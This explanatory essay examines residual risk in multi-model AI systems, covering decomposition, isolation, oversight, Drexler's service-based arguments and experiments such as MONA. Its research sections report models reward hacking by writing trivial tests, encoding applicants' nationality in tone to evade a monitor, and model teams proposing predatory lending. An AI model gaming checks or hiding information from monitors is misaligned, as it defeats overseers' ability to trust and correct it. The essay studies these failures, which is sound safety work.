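# What risk remains when AI systems are split into parts and overseen

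## What are decomposed and overseen AI systems, and what is residual risk?

A compound system is an AI system in which two or more models, together with tools and ordinary software, produce one result. The models are usually large language models, which learn from text to write prose and code and can also run commands when a builder connects them to other software. A component is one model in one role, with its own instructions, inputs and permissions. Builders often use decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks for separate components. They also add overseers, which are models or people that check other components' work and can reject it. Offices have long divided and checked work in this way. For example, the clerk who prepares a large payment is seldom the one who signs it. Builders hope that a divided and supervised AI system will be safer than one model that does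 everything.

Companies already use such systems routinely. The AI company Anthropic sells one that reviews changes to computer programs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of models that searches each proposed change for bugs in parallel, filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. A person still decides whether to approve each change. Anthropic runs the system on nearly every change its own engineers propose, and the share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Outside the AI companies, the software firm Databricks recorded a 327% rise in multi-agent use over four months of 2025, according to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*. The data covered more than 20,000 organisations, though the growth rate gives little indication of how many had such systems to begin with.

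Most decomposed AI systems that work today have a fairly simple structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Models cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and reply, but they struggle to work together as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

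### An example system

An online shop wants to let customers download a list of their past orders. A programmer gives this request to a compound system of five models.

The first is the orchestrator, the component that divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. It has one worker model write the server function that fetches orders from the database, a second write the web page with the download button, and a third write automatic tests. Each worker returns its code with a short summary. A message that passes work from one component to the next is called a handoff, and the next component often sees only the summary. The orchestrator joins the three pieces and sends them to a reviewer model, which accepts them or returns them with objections. Once the reviewer accepts them, a person at the shop reads its report and approves or refuses the release. The orchestrator also keeps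 a file of notes on finished changes and consults it when dividing up the next one.

The design combines two standard patterns from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). In one, a lead model delegates pieces of work to other models. In the other, one model produces something and another checks it, and they repeat this until the output passes or the attempts run out. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, splitting work between models uses three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as a single model needs for an equivalent task, partly because components repeat each other's background material and summarise their results for handoffs.

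### Decomposition, isolation and oversight

The shop's system contains three safeguards that people often confuse. Decomposition means each part does little. Isolation means each part can see and affect little. Oversight means another party checks the work. The three guard against different things, and a builder can use any one without the others.

Decomposition gives each component a bounded task, one with a limited scope, duration and budget. The worker that writes the web page, for example, hands over the page and stops. This is meant to keep any one model from carrying a long plan of its own through the whole job, and Eric Drexler's proposal to provide advanced AI as a collection of services relies largely on such bounded tasks. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that separating functions such as planning, execution and checking also confines faults within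 known boundaries and makes them easier to diagnose.

Splitting the work does not by itself make the pieces bounded. Anthropic also describes "agent teams", in which workers stay active across many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the project. The orchestrator still holds the whole task, however small the workers' pieces are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that delegates generally cannot see the full task. Workers would therefore have trouble noticing if the orchestrator divided it badly.

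Isolation limits the damage a component can do if it makes a mistake or is misled by hostile text, because it can only act within its permissions. The page-writing worker can edit the files for the page, but it cannot open the customer database or read what the other workers are doing. In principle, components that cannot reach each other also cannot coordinate without the orchestrator detecting it, but in July 2026 a group of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves anyway.

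Everyday products offer isolation as a setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each delegated model (a "subagent") has its own context window, the text it can see, and can have its own tools and permissions. But according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent whose definition lists no tools inherits all of them, so a programmer could split a job among ten subagents without usefully isolating any of them. Bugs can also break the isolation. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate copy of the project to work in, but before version 2.1.203 the subagent's commands could run in the main copy, for instance if the separate one disappeared mid-task.

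Oversight is meant to catch whatever the other two let through, including faults that appear only when the pieces are combined. It doesn't require decomposition, since one model can write an entire program and a second can check it. The overseer does need a standard to check against. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. The shop's reviewer needs more specific questions, such as whether each customer can download only their own orders. What the overseer sees also matters. The person at the shop reads the reviewer's report and not the code, so that person is in effect overseeing the reviewer.

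Tighter isolation gives more protection against a misbehaving component but less against misunderstandings, because a worker that sees little depends on handoffs for everything else it needs to know. Anthropic gives the example of a security checker that finds a flaw in how a program verifies its users. The flaw is also relevant to the work of a second model, which is assessing the program's overall design, but the finding has to go through the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters and pass it on. After several such handoffs, critical details are often lost.

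### Residual risk

Suppose the shop's server function returns the orders for whatever customer number it receives, and the web page sends it the number of the customer who has logged in. Both workers have followed their instructions, but neither was told to check that the number belongs to the logged-in customer. The number is visible in the page's address, so anyone who changes it can download a stranger's orders. The tests still pass because they only request the orders of the customer they log in as.

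Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode from a risk. A failure mode is the specific mechanism by which a system can fail, while a risk also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences are. Here, the failure mode is the missing check, and the risk depends on how often the system produces similar gaps and what information the order lists contain.

Residual risk is the part of that risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines it in *residual risk* (2013) as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken", and the US standards agency uses nearly the same wording for computer security in NIST's *residual risk*. As an invented example, if one change in 100 contains a gap of this kind and the reviewer catches nine in ten, then one change in 1,000 reaches the person with the gap still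 in it. If the person catches half of those, one in 2,000 goes live. The shop would have to measure the person's catch rate on changes the reviewer had already passed, because someone who spots most gaps in general may spot few of the ones the reviewer missed.

The IEC entry also distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's measures. This matters for compound systems because the designer and the user are often different organisations. The company that sells the coding system supplies the reviewer and the permission settings, while the shop decides which permissions to grant and who signs off the release. A shop that grants every permission and approves releases without checking them has a much higher residual risk than the seller's tests would suggest.

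Engineers assign residual risk to the whole system. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The leak at the shop is a fair example, since neither worker's code is dangerous alone. The same server function would be harmless behind a gateway that checked logins. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the general point that accidents can come from components that have not failed but interact in unsafe ways.

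Residual risk includes any risk that the safeguards add. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A reviewer model could also cause harm, though milder, if the programmers at the shop came to trust it and stopped reading the code themselves.

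The European Commission's *Article 9*, from the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to an acceptable level. For stand-alone high-risk systems, this duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A shop's download button would hardly count as high-risk, but the same reasoning applies, because a dozen hazards that are each tolerable can add up to an intolerable overall risk.

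Decomposition can still be useful. Dulac and colleagues credit the safety of air traffic control to dividing the airspace into sectors that do not interact and strictly limiting how aircraft pass from one sector to the next. Nowaczyk argues that the reliability of AI systems comes mainly from how builders divide a system and constrain the messages between its parts, for example by requiring a fixed format that ordinary software can check.

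Others doubt that AI systems can be separated so neatly into parts. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, compare them to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that spoiled the taste. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and a remark about a bad day leads to a formal report. Testing each component in isolation would miss this escalation.

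The disagreement depends largely on what the parts pass to each other. Two air traffic sectors exchange a few known facts about an aircraft. The shop's orchestrator and workers exchange free text, and nothing in that text shows when a sentence about logins is missing. In this respect, the shop's system is more like the soup. Its builder could make it somewhat more like the airspace by requiring every worker to list, in a fixed form, the checks its code performs and the checks it relies on others to perform.

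### Goals and drift

The leak was an accident. A compound system might also go wrong by working effectively towards an outcome nobody wanted. We need two more terms to describe that kind of failure.

A system is goal-directed, in the plain sense, when assuming that it pursues some outcome predicts its behaviour better than a description without goals does. Suppose the orchestrator tells the worker that writes the server function to make sure the function passes a set of checks before handing it over. The worker runs the code, reads the error message, rewrites a line and tries again. If a software library is missing, it finds another. Nobody could list these steps in advance, but "it will do what gets the checks to pass" predicts them well. The script that copies finished code to the shop's server, by contrast, goes through the same steps every time and halts at the first error, so assuming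 it has a goal doesn't help predict what it will do.

The definition doesn't require wants or awareness, and it applies to a group of components as well as to a single one. The goal that predicts the behaviour can also differ from the goal in the instructions. If the worker deletes a check that its function keeps failing, we could have predicted that from the goal "get the checks to pass" but not from the instructed goal, "write a correct function".

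Drift is a gradual change in what a system in effect pursues that nobody decided on. The shop's orchestrator could drift through its file of notes, even if every note is accurate. After a few rejections, it records that small changes get through review faster. It starts to cut requests into smaller pieces, and then to put off the awkward parts. Some months later, the system produces a steady stream of changes that pass review, but most of what customers asked for is still waiting to be done.

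Human organisations drift too. Dulac and colleagues quote an account of NASA's Space Shuttle programme in which fears about budgets and the programme's survival "gradually eroded a number of vital procedures". Something similar can happen to a language model within a single long task. Reid and colleagues note that a model may lose track of the overall objective as its context window fills.

Any system built like the shop's raises two questions. Which failures still get through after the builder has split the work, isolated the parts and assigned someone to check the result? And can the system as a whole acquire an aim that no person chose and that appears in no component's instructions?

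## Which dangers does splitting work into bounded tasks reduce?

Eric Drexler made the most developed case for splitting up AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the 2010s, most writing on the dangers of advanced AI described a single agent with plans of its own. Drexler proposed that the same capability could come from a large collection of services that each perform a task and stop. For example, one service might translate a text, and another might design a better translator. He allowed that the services might far exceed human ability, and asked what a builder could still rely on if they did.

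Four of his arguments apply to compound systems. Each describes a way to prevent a different failure and rests on different assumptions, so a builder can lose the benefit of one and keep the others.

### Why a short task gives little reason to scheme

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. They would try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gain resources. Drexler illustrates the thesis with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine whose goal was to play the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

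Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Bostrom also held that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goal can be, so a very intelligent system can have a very small goal. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. More intelligence would improve the translation without widening the goal. Getting more computers next week would not help the system translate a sentence due now, and it would gain nothing by resisting shutdown after delivering the translation.

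He adds that if developers score a system on its computing time and side effects as well as its results, harder optimisation removes planning that the task doesn't need. Similarly, engineers who optimise a car for racing end up with one that can't carry a load of passengers.

Splitting work into bounded tasks reduces the danger of long-range scheming by one model. For example, a worker at the online shop might plant a weakness in the download page now to exploit it in six months. If the worker's task really ends when it hands over the page, it has no use for the weakness.

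Splitting work into bounded tasks helps only if the limits cover effort and time as well as subject matter. Minsky's chess player had the narrow task of winning a single game, but it went wrong because nothing limited the resources it could use to win. An instruction to "make sure the function passes its tests" has the same problem unless it comes with a limit on effort and time.

The component also has to pursue the task it was given and nothing else. That was easier to assume in 2019, when a translation system had learned only to translate. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but today one language model can translate a letter and plan a delivery route. Its developer trains it once for thousands of uses, so the developer has little reason to remove abilities that a given task doesn't need. The limits of each task are mostly in the instructions,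 and the model was trained without those limits.

Drexler has since described several ways in which AI systems could still acquire goals. *The Resource Frame*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects that he revised in January 2026, notes that language models learn from the writing of people who want to survive and who pursue power, and that they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can also produce goal-directed behaviour, as can a design that keeps a goal active from one session to the next. He treats these as risks of particular design choices, which builders can address, rather than as consequences of intelligence itself.

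That seems right, but it weakens the argument that bounded tasks reduce danger. Although a short task reduces what a model can gain by scheming, it doesn't remove a disposition the model brings from its training. A model that is imitating a character who resists shutdown may not be calculating gains at all.

### Why a component cannot pass on what it never had

Drexler grants that neural networks are opaque and may remain so, but he argues that builders can still control them by choosing their inputs. Information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some things that its inputs don't state, but only within limits. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

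The restriction applies throughout a chain of components. If the worker that writes the shop's web page has never seen a customer's address, the reviewer can't learn the address from that worker, even if the two have invented a private code. Of the four arguments, this one assumes the least about the components, because it holds however intelligent they are and whatever they are trying to do. The restriction blocks leaks and any hidden plan that depends on a fact the components don't have.

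The builder needs to know what each component has had access to. This is feasible for the shop's customer records, because they sit in a database the page-writing worker can't open, but not for general knowledge. A large language model has been trained on text about computer security, how reviewers check code, and probably AI systems that deceive their overseers. Two components that run on the same model share all of this knowledge before they exchange any messages.

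The barriers between components also have to work. They failed in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, according to an outside estimate in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Such a case doesn't disprove Drexler's rule, but the rule is then not much use, because nobody can tell what information a component has once an unknown channel connects it to hundreds of others.

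### Why collusion between rivals is fragile

A builder who doesn't trust one model's answer can ask several models and have them criticise each other. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler responds by listing what successful collusion would require and what would disrupt it.

His 2019 list had five pairs of conditions. He added a sixth pair, on communication, when he restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects, January 2025). The table compares his conditions with the online shop's coding system.

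| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| Few components | Many components | Five models |
| The deception works even if some refuse to join | A single refusal exposes it | The reviewer can reject the code alone, so it would have to join |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Different instructions, but perhaps the same model in all five roles |
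| Free communication | A few limited channels | Workers report only to the orchestrator |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | One-off decisions, mostly unobserved | Workers start afresh each time, but the orchestrator keeps notes |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Components know little of the wider situation | Workers see only their own piece |

Drexler mainly argues that builders already have good engineering reasons to choose the options in the middle column. They ask for several competing proposals to improve the best one. They use varied critics to catch more mistakes, and any one of those critics can expose a deception. They apply a fixed model without memory to one problem after another because this gives stable results. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system more trustworthy.

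He also considers a harder case, in which superintelligent systems infer each other's existence and coordinate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also infer that other, different systems exist, including judges and competitors with opposing roles, and would see that joining a deception was risky.

Rivals can protect against a false or harmful proposal going through because nobody able to see the problem has a reason to object. How much protection they give depends heavily on the third row of the table. Suppose each of five critics misses a certain kind of deception one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all five miss it once in 100,000 times. If they are copies of one model that always miss it together, it gets through one time in ten, the same as with a single critic. This can happen without collusion if the critics share a blind spot, and builders have to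 measure whether a given set of critics does.

Companies can get some variety from a single model by giving each copy different instructions, tools and information. This creates opposed roles, but it may not create the different histories Drexler asks for, since the copies had the same training.

The communication row looks less reliable than it did in 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to build their own communication systems. Rivalry doesn't guarantee honest behaviour either. Clark also describes a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind built to solve mathematics problems and that started cheating and counter-cheating.

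### Why a group of rational agents need not act as one

Drexler's remaining argument is that a system built from highly rational agents need not behave as a single agent with its own utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that a system made of such agents must also behave as one agent with a utility function. If they were right, decomposition would be pointless as a safeguard, because the parts would together form the single scheming agent that builders were trying to avoid.

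Drexler calls the case for this view "extraordinarily weak", partly because the theorem requires so little. A system that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with anything. A system can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense without having any ambitions.

A system made of rational agents is not necessarily rational as a whole, either. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. A group can fail to have a utility function. In an invented example, three reviewer models rank three versions of the shop's download page, and the majority decides.

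- Reviewer 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Reviewer 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Reviewer 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Drexler's last point is that a user dealing with several agents can question one separately from its rival, which is impossible with a single agent. Treating the group as one agent overlooks this option.

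These points refute the claim that a group *must* act as a single agent, but it still might. Drexler acknowledges that a builder can combine services into something that behaves exactly like a unitary agent, that troublesome behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, and that perverse interactions among services "will likely be a routine occurrence". He also expects a whole economy of AI services to show some pull towards resources and self-preservation, although he doesn't think this amounts to a will.

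The argument is most reassuring when nothing in the design steers the components towards one outcome. In the shop's system, the orchestrator steers them, so its goal predicts the system's behaviour fairly well. The majority vote in the example has no component in that role, but few coding systems use majority votes.

### The Open Agency Model

By 2023, large language models had made a single general system look much easier to build than a collection of narrow ones. Drexler responded with an essay on the Open Agency Model, which shifts the focus of the argument from what the components can do to how a builder arranges them. The model separates proposing plans, evaluating them, choosing one and acting on it, which a single agent would combine.

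Suppose the shop wants to move its order records to a cheaper storage company. Three models each write a plan. Several others look for faults in the plans and compare their costs. The manager reads the comparison and picks a plan. Worker models then carry out the steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while a monitoring model reports to the manager, who can change the plan at any stage. Drexler's 2025 version explicitly gives the choice to people, with competing AI systems advising them, and makes oversight a separate role.

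This arrangement makes it harder for a model to hide a plan. A single agent can act on a plan without stating it, but here separate workers carry out the plan, so the planner has to write down what they need. Drexler notes that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The arrangement also guards against unchecked action, since a proposal has no effect until someone selects it, and most are discarded. Resistance to correction becomes less of a problem too, because an agent with a fixed goal might defend it, but a planning model receives its goal with each request, and that goal can change from one request to the next.

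Drexler's account describes roles, and he warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One large, highly capable model could fill every role. His account therefore already allowed for present systems, in which this is common, but using one model this way changes what safety depends on. A narrow translation system stays within its task because it can't do anything else, whereas a general model acting as planner stays within its role because its permissions and instructions keep it there.

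The separation also depends on people and critics understanding a plan the same way as the workers who carry it out. Drexler claims only that plans have to make sense to the next component, and he adds a caveat about whether people can follow them. If the same model writes and executes the plan, a phrase that looks innocent to the manager could mean more to the worker.

Drexler's most recent articles differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* observes that compound systems have become dominant and concludes that trustworthy results can come from the structure, with no single component critical. This is hard to reconcile with most of the systems companies build, because in a coding team with one orchestrator, the orchestrator is obviously critical. *The Resource Frame* makes the weaker claim that structured agencies reduce risk without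 eliminating it, and says that the pattern "addresses some failure modes, mitigates others, and leaves some unaddressed".

In the same article, he argues that he needs only one kind of design that stays bounded to refute the claim that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent. That logic is sound, but a shop owner can't use it to find out whether the system she has bought is one of the safe designs.

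### MONA, a test of short-sighted training

Little of this reasoning has been tested directly in experiments. The closest test comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a method that builds the boundary into training. The method is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which a model combines two or more steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and no single step is enough alone. For example, an early step might weaken the test that a later step has to pass.

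The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that each action maximises the reward for that action plus the rewards it can expect later:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … (later rewards may count for somewhat less)

MONA adjusts it to maximise only two things:

*r*₁ + *a*₁

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, and *a*₁ is an overseer's judgment of how much that step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. At the second step the model maximises *r*₂ + *a*₂, and so on. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge from the action alone, without looking at what happened afterwards.

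Farquhar and colleagues show formally that under this rule a model has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad step look good.

They compared the two methods in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

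The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, many with the same expected answer, which made it trivial to write code that passed. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

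In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's tight finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but recommended "careful consideration" for an English teacher with the same figures. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly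 the best score available without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

In a small grid world with two blocks, a program earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a block going in. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and score twice. With a planning horizon of one step, as in MONA, the program pushed in a single block as intended.

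The loan experiment is also relevant to Drexler's rule about information. The second step saw only the rewritten text, and a monitor checked every word, but nationality still got through because the first step had access to it. To keep a fact out of a decision, a builder has to withhold it from the component that writes the handoff, since forbidding that component to mention it isn't enough.

A variant of the same experiment challenges another of Drexler's claims, that fixed functions can't collude because they can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. The researchers had a frozen model, which could no longer learn, make the loan decision from the rewritten application, and used the outcome in place of the overseer's approval. The model in training soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, and the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. Only one of the two models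 had to learn for this to happen. Builders who train one component against the results of another should therefore expect the first to learn to steer the second.

MONA excludes plans that people can't understand, so it loses excellent plans along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA-trained player would have had great difficulty learning that move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers advise against using MONA on today's systems, which can do only limited harm, and recommend better monitoring first.

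Splitting work into bounded tasks doesn't help when a single step is itself bad. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers. Builders have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a highly capable model. The method also doesn't remove tendencies that come from elsewhere in a model's training. If developers have given the model a character, it may carry out multi-step schemes that this stage of training never rewarded.

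For the shop, it matters that MONA limits how a model is trained, not just what it is told to do. In MONA's experiments, models never gained anything during training by setting up a later step. A typical coding worker, however, runs on a general model, and developers increasingly train such models with reinforcement learning over many steps. Giving that model a short task limits what it can do during that task, but doesn't undo the effects of its earlier training.

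*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), a follow-up study, shows how much MONA's results depend on the overseer. It confirms the original contrast in the grid world, with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with a perfect overseer. The researchers could build that overseer only because they already knew the right behaviour and could compute the approval from it. With an overseer that had to learn what to approve, the best run in a set of small pilot experiments still showed no hacking, but the program failed at the task most of the time. It did what its designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

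## Do well-behaved models stay well behaved when they work together?

Drexler asked how to get safe results from untrusted models. Other researchers have asked whether a group of trusted models deserves as much trust as each model does alone.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in the 2010s to build very capable AI from such models through a process called amplification. It begins with a weak assistant that behaves well, or with a person. Each of many copies of the assistant works on a small piece of a hard question, and the group combines their answers. The group can answer harder questions than any of its members, so developers train a new model to imitate it. This gives them a single, faster assistant with roughly the group's ability, which they can copy to start the next round. If every round preserves good behaviour, the final system will be much more capable than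 the first assistant and just as well behaved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that a system can behave badly even if all its parts behave well. He compared Christiano's group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols and produces fluent replies. That person couldn't use the room to order their favourite dish, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, if thousands of kind people each spent one day on a fragment of a calculation that designs something harmful, their kindness would have no effect, because none of them would understand what the calculation was for.

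Yudkowsky argued that even if the parts of a system are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend, it doesn't follow that the whole system is. He didn't claim that every such system must go wrong. Christiano's argument needed a further premise, and Yudkowsky couldn't tell what it was.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough to make the whole system aligned. He thought harmful behaviour comes from particular pressures in a system. For example, a process that keeps whatever wins people's approval ends up selecting behaviour that misleads them. He hoped builders could keep such pressures out of both the individual agents and the method of combining them. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

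Recent experiments with teams of language models don't settle it, because they use finished models and leave out the repeated training. But they do test the assumption, which both men rejected, that models that behave well separately will behave well together. Builders make this assumption when they test each model separately and then connect them.

### A proof with three capabilities

When safety means being unable to do a forbidden thing, safe components can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a very small formal example of two components that can do the forbidden thing together, though neither can do it alone.

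Suppose the online shop adds two components. One answers customers' questions, so it can read their records but can't send anything outside the company. The other can email anyone because it sends the newsletter, but it has no access to the records. The shop forbids sending customer records to outsiders.

Call reading the records *u*₁, sending email *u*₂ and the forbidden leak *f*. There is one rule, which is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* possible. To find everything that a set of capabilities leads to, Spera applies each rule whose conditions the set already meets, adds the result to the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure, written *cl*:

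*cl*({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

*cl*({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

*cl*({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The first two sets don't contain *f*, so each component passes a safety check on its own. The third does.

The failure depends on a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, any route to *f* would start from a single capability, and the component that held it could reach *f* alone. Checking the components one by one would then be enough. But Spera found rules with several conditions in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public collections. Most of these rules are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often combining components is dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a travel assistant needs flight results, hotel results and the customer's profile before it can work out the best price.

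Spera admits that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have long known the same structure, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine separate privileges. The proof is useful because it shows that we can't assume a system is unable to do something just because none of its components can. A builder can still check the combined list of capabilities directly, and the calculation is fast, but she needs to know all the rules. That is much easier for database permissions than for the things a language model might work out for itself.

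The paper also argues that better component design can't repair the failure, but this is true only once the components combine their capabilities. At the shop, the two components can leak records only if the records can pass from one to the other, which isolation is meant to prevent.

The proof covers the components' capabilities but not their aims, and neither component in the example is trying to leak anything. In Spera's framework, removing something from a safe system always leaves it safe, because a smaller set of capabilities can't lead to more than a larger one. But in practice, removing the shop's reviewer could make the system much less safe, because the reviewer affects how the other components use their capabilities.

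The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* extends the point from abilities to behavior. A group can lack properties that all its members have, such as accepting correction. A short proof can't show how often this happens, so researchers have to compare teams with single models.

### The same model, alone and in a team

Earlier research showed that an outsider can combine several safe models for a harmful purpose. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied teams that nobody was attacking. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single model and to a team running on that model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its Claude Opus 4.1.

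Ten of the tasks took place in an imaginary consultancy. Each client's request resembled conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Team members had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed each other in rounds while a communications director wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single model a list of the roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion before writing.

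A panel of seven language models graded each proposal on two scales. The business score rewarded specific, fast and profitable advice. The ethics score measured agreement with Anthropic's constitution, a public document describing how its Claude models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departed from the constitution, not necessarily that it was unethical.

In the other two tasks, the models wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which intensive-care patients should get expensive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted the results, so these tasks didn't need graders.

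On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single models. The difference was large in the loan task, in which a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. The bank mentioned that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. The single model refused to target them and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding postcodes with low household incomes, offering loans that customers would refinance every 18 months, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

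Refusals get full marks for ethics, but single models' more frequent refusals explain only about 22% of their lead. Shen and colleagues found that the single model was ahead by 2.92 points on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, and still ahead by 2.27 after they removed every refusal. Most of the gap therefore comes from proposals that did attempt what the client wanted.

The model graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To test this, the researchers paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. They told the raters to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and to give no credit for careful language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for the single model and 0.38 for the teams. The model graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat wider gap. The raters were not ethicists,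 and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed.

The business scores are harder to interpret. Under the grading instructions, a proposal loses points if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. A model that refuses to exploit poor borrowers therefore loses business points almost automatically, so the finding that teams are "more effective" partly follows from how the researchers defined effectiveness. They also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the study shows what teams tend to do in such conflicts but not how often the conflicts arise in ordinary work.

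### How good intentions got lost

Transcripts of the teams' work point to two mechanisms. The first is close to what Yudkowsky described. Once the team had divided the task, many members saw only part of it. In the loan task, some members worked on financial projections and market research, but no one was assigned to consider whether the plan as a whole was predatory. The single model saw the whole request and almost always discussed the ethics explicitly.

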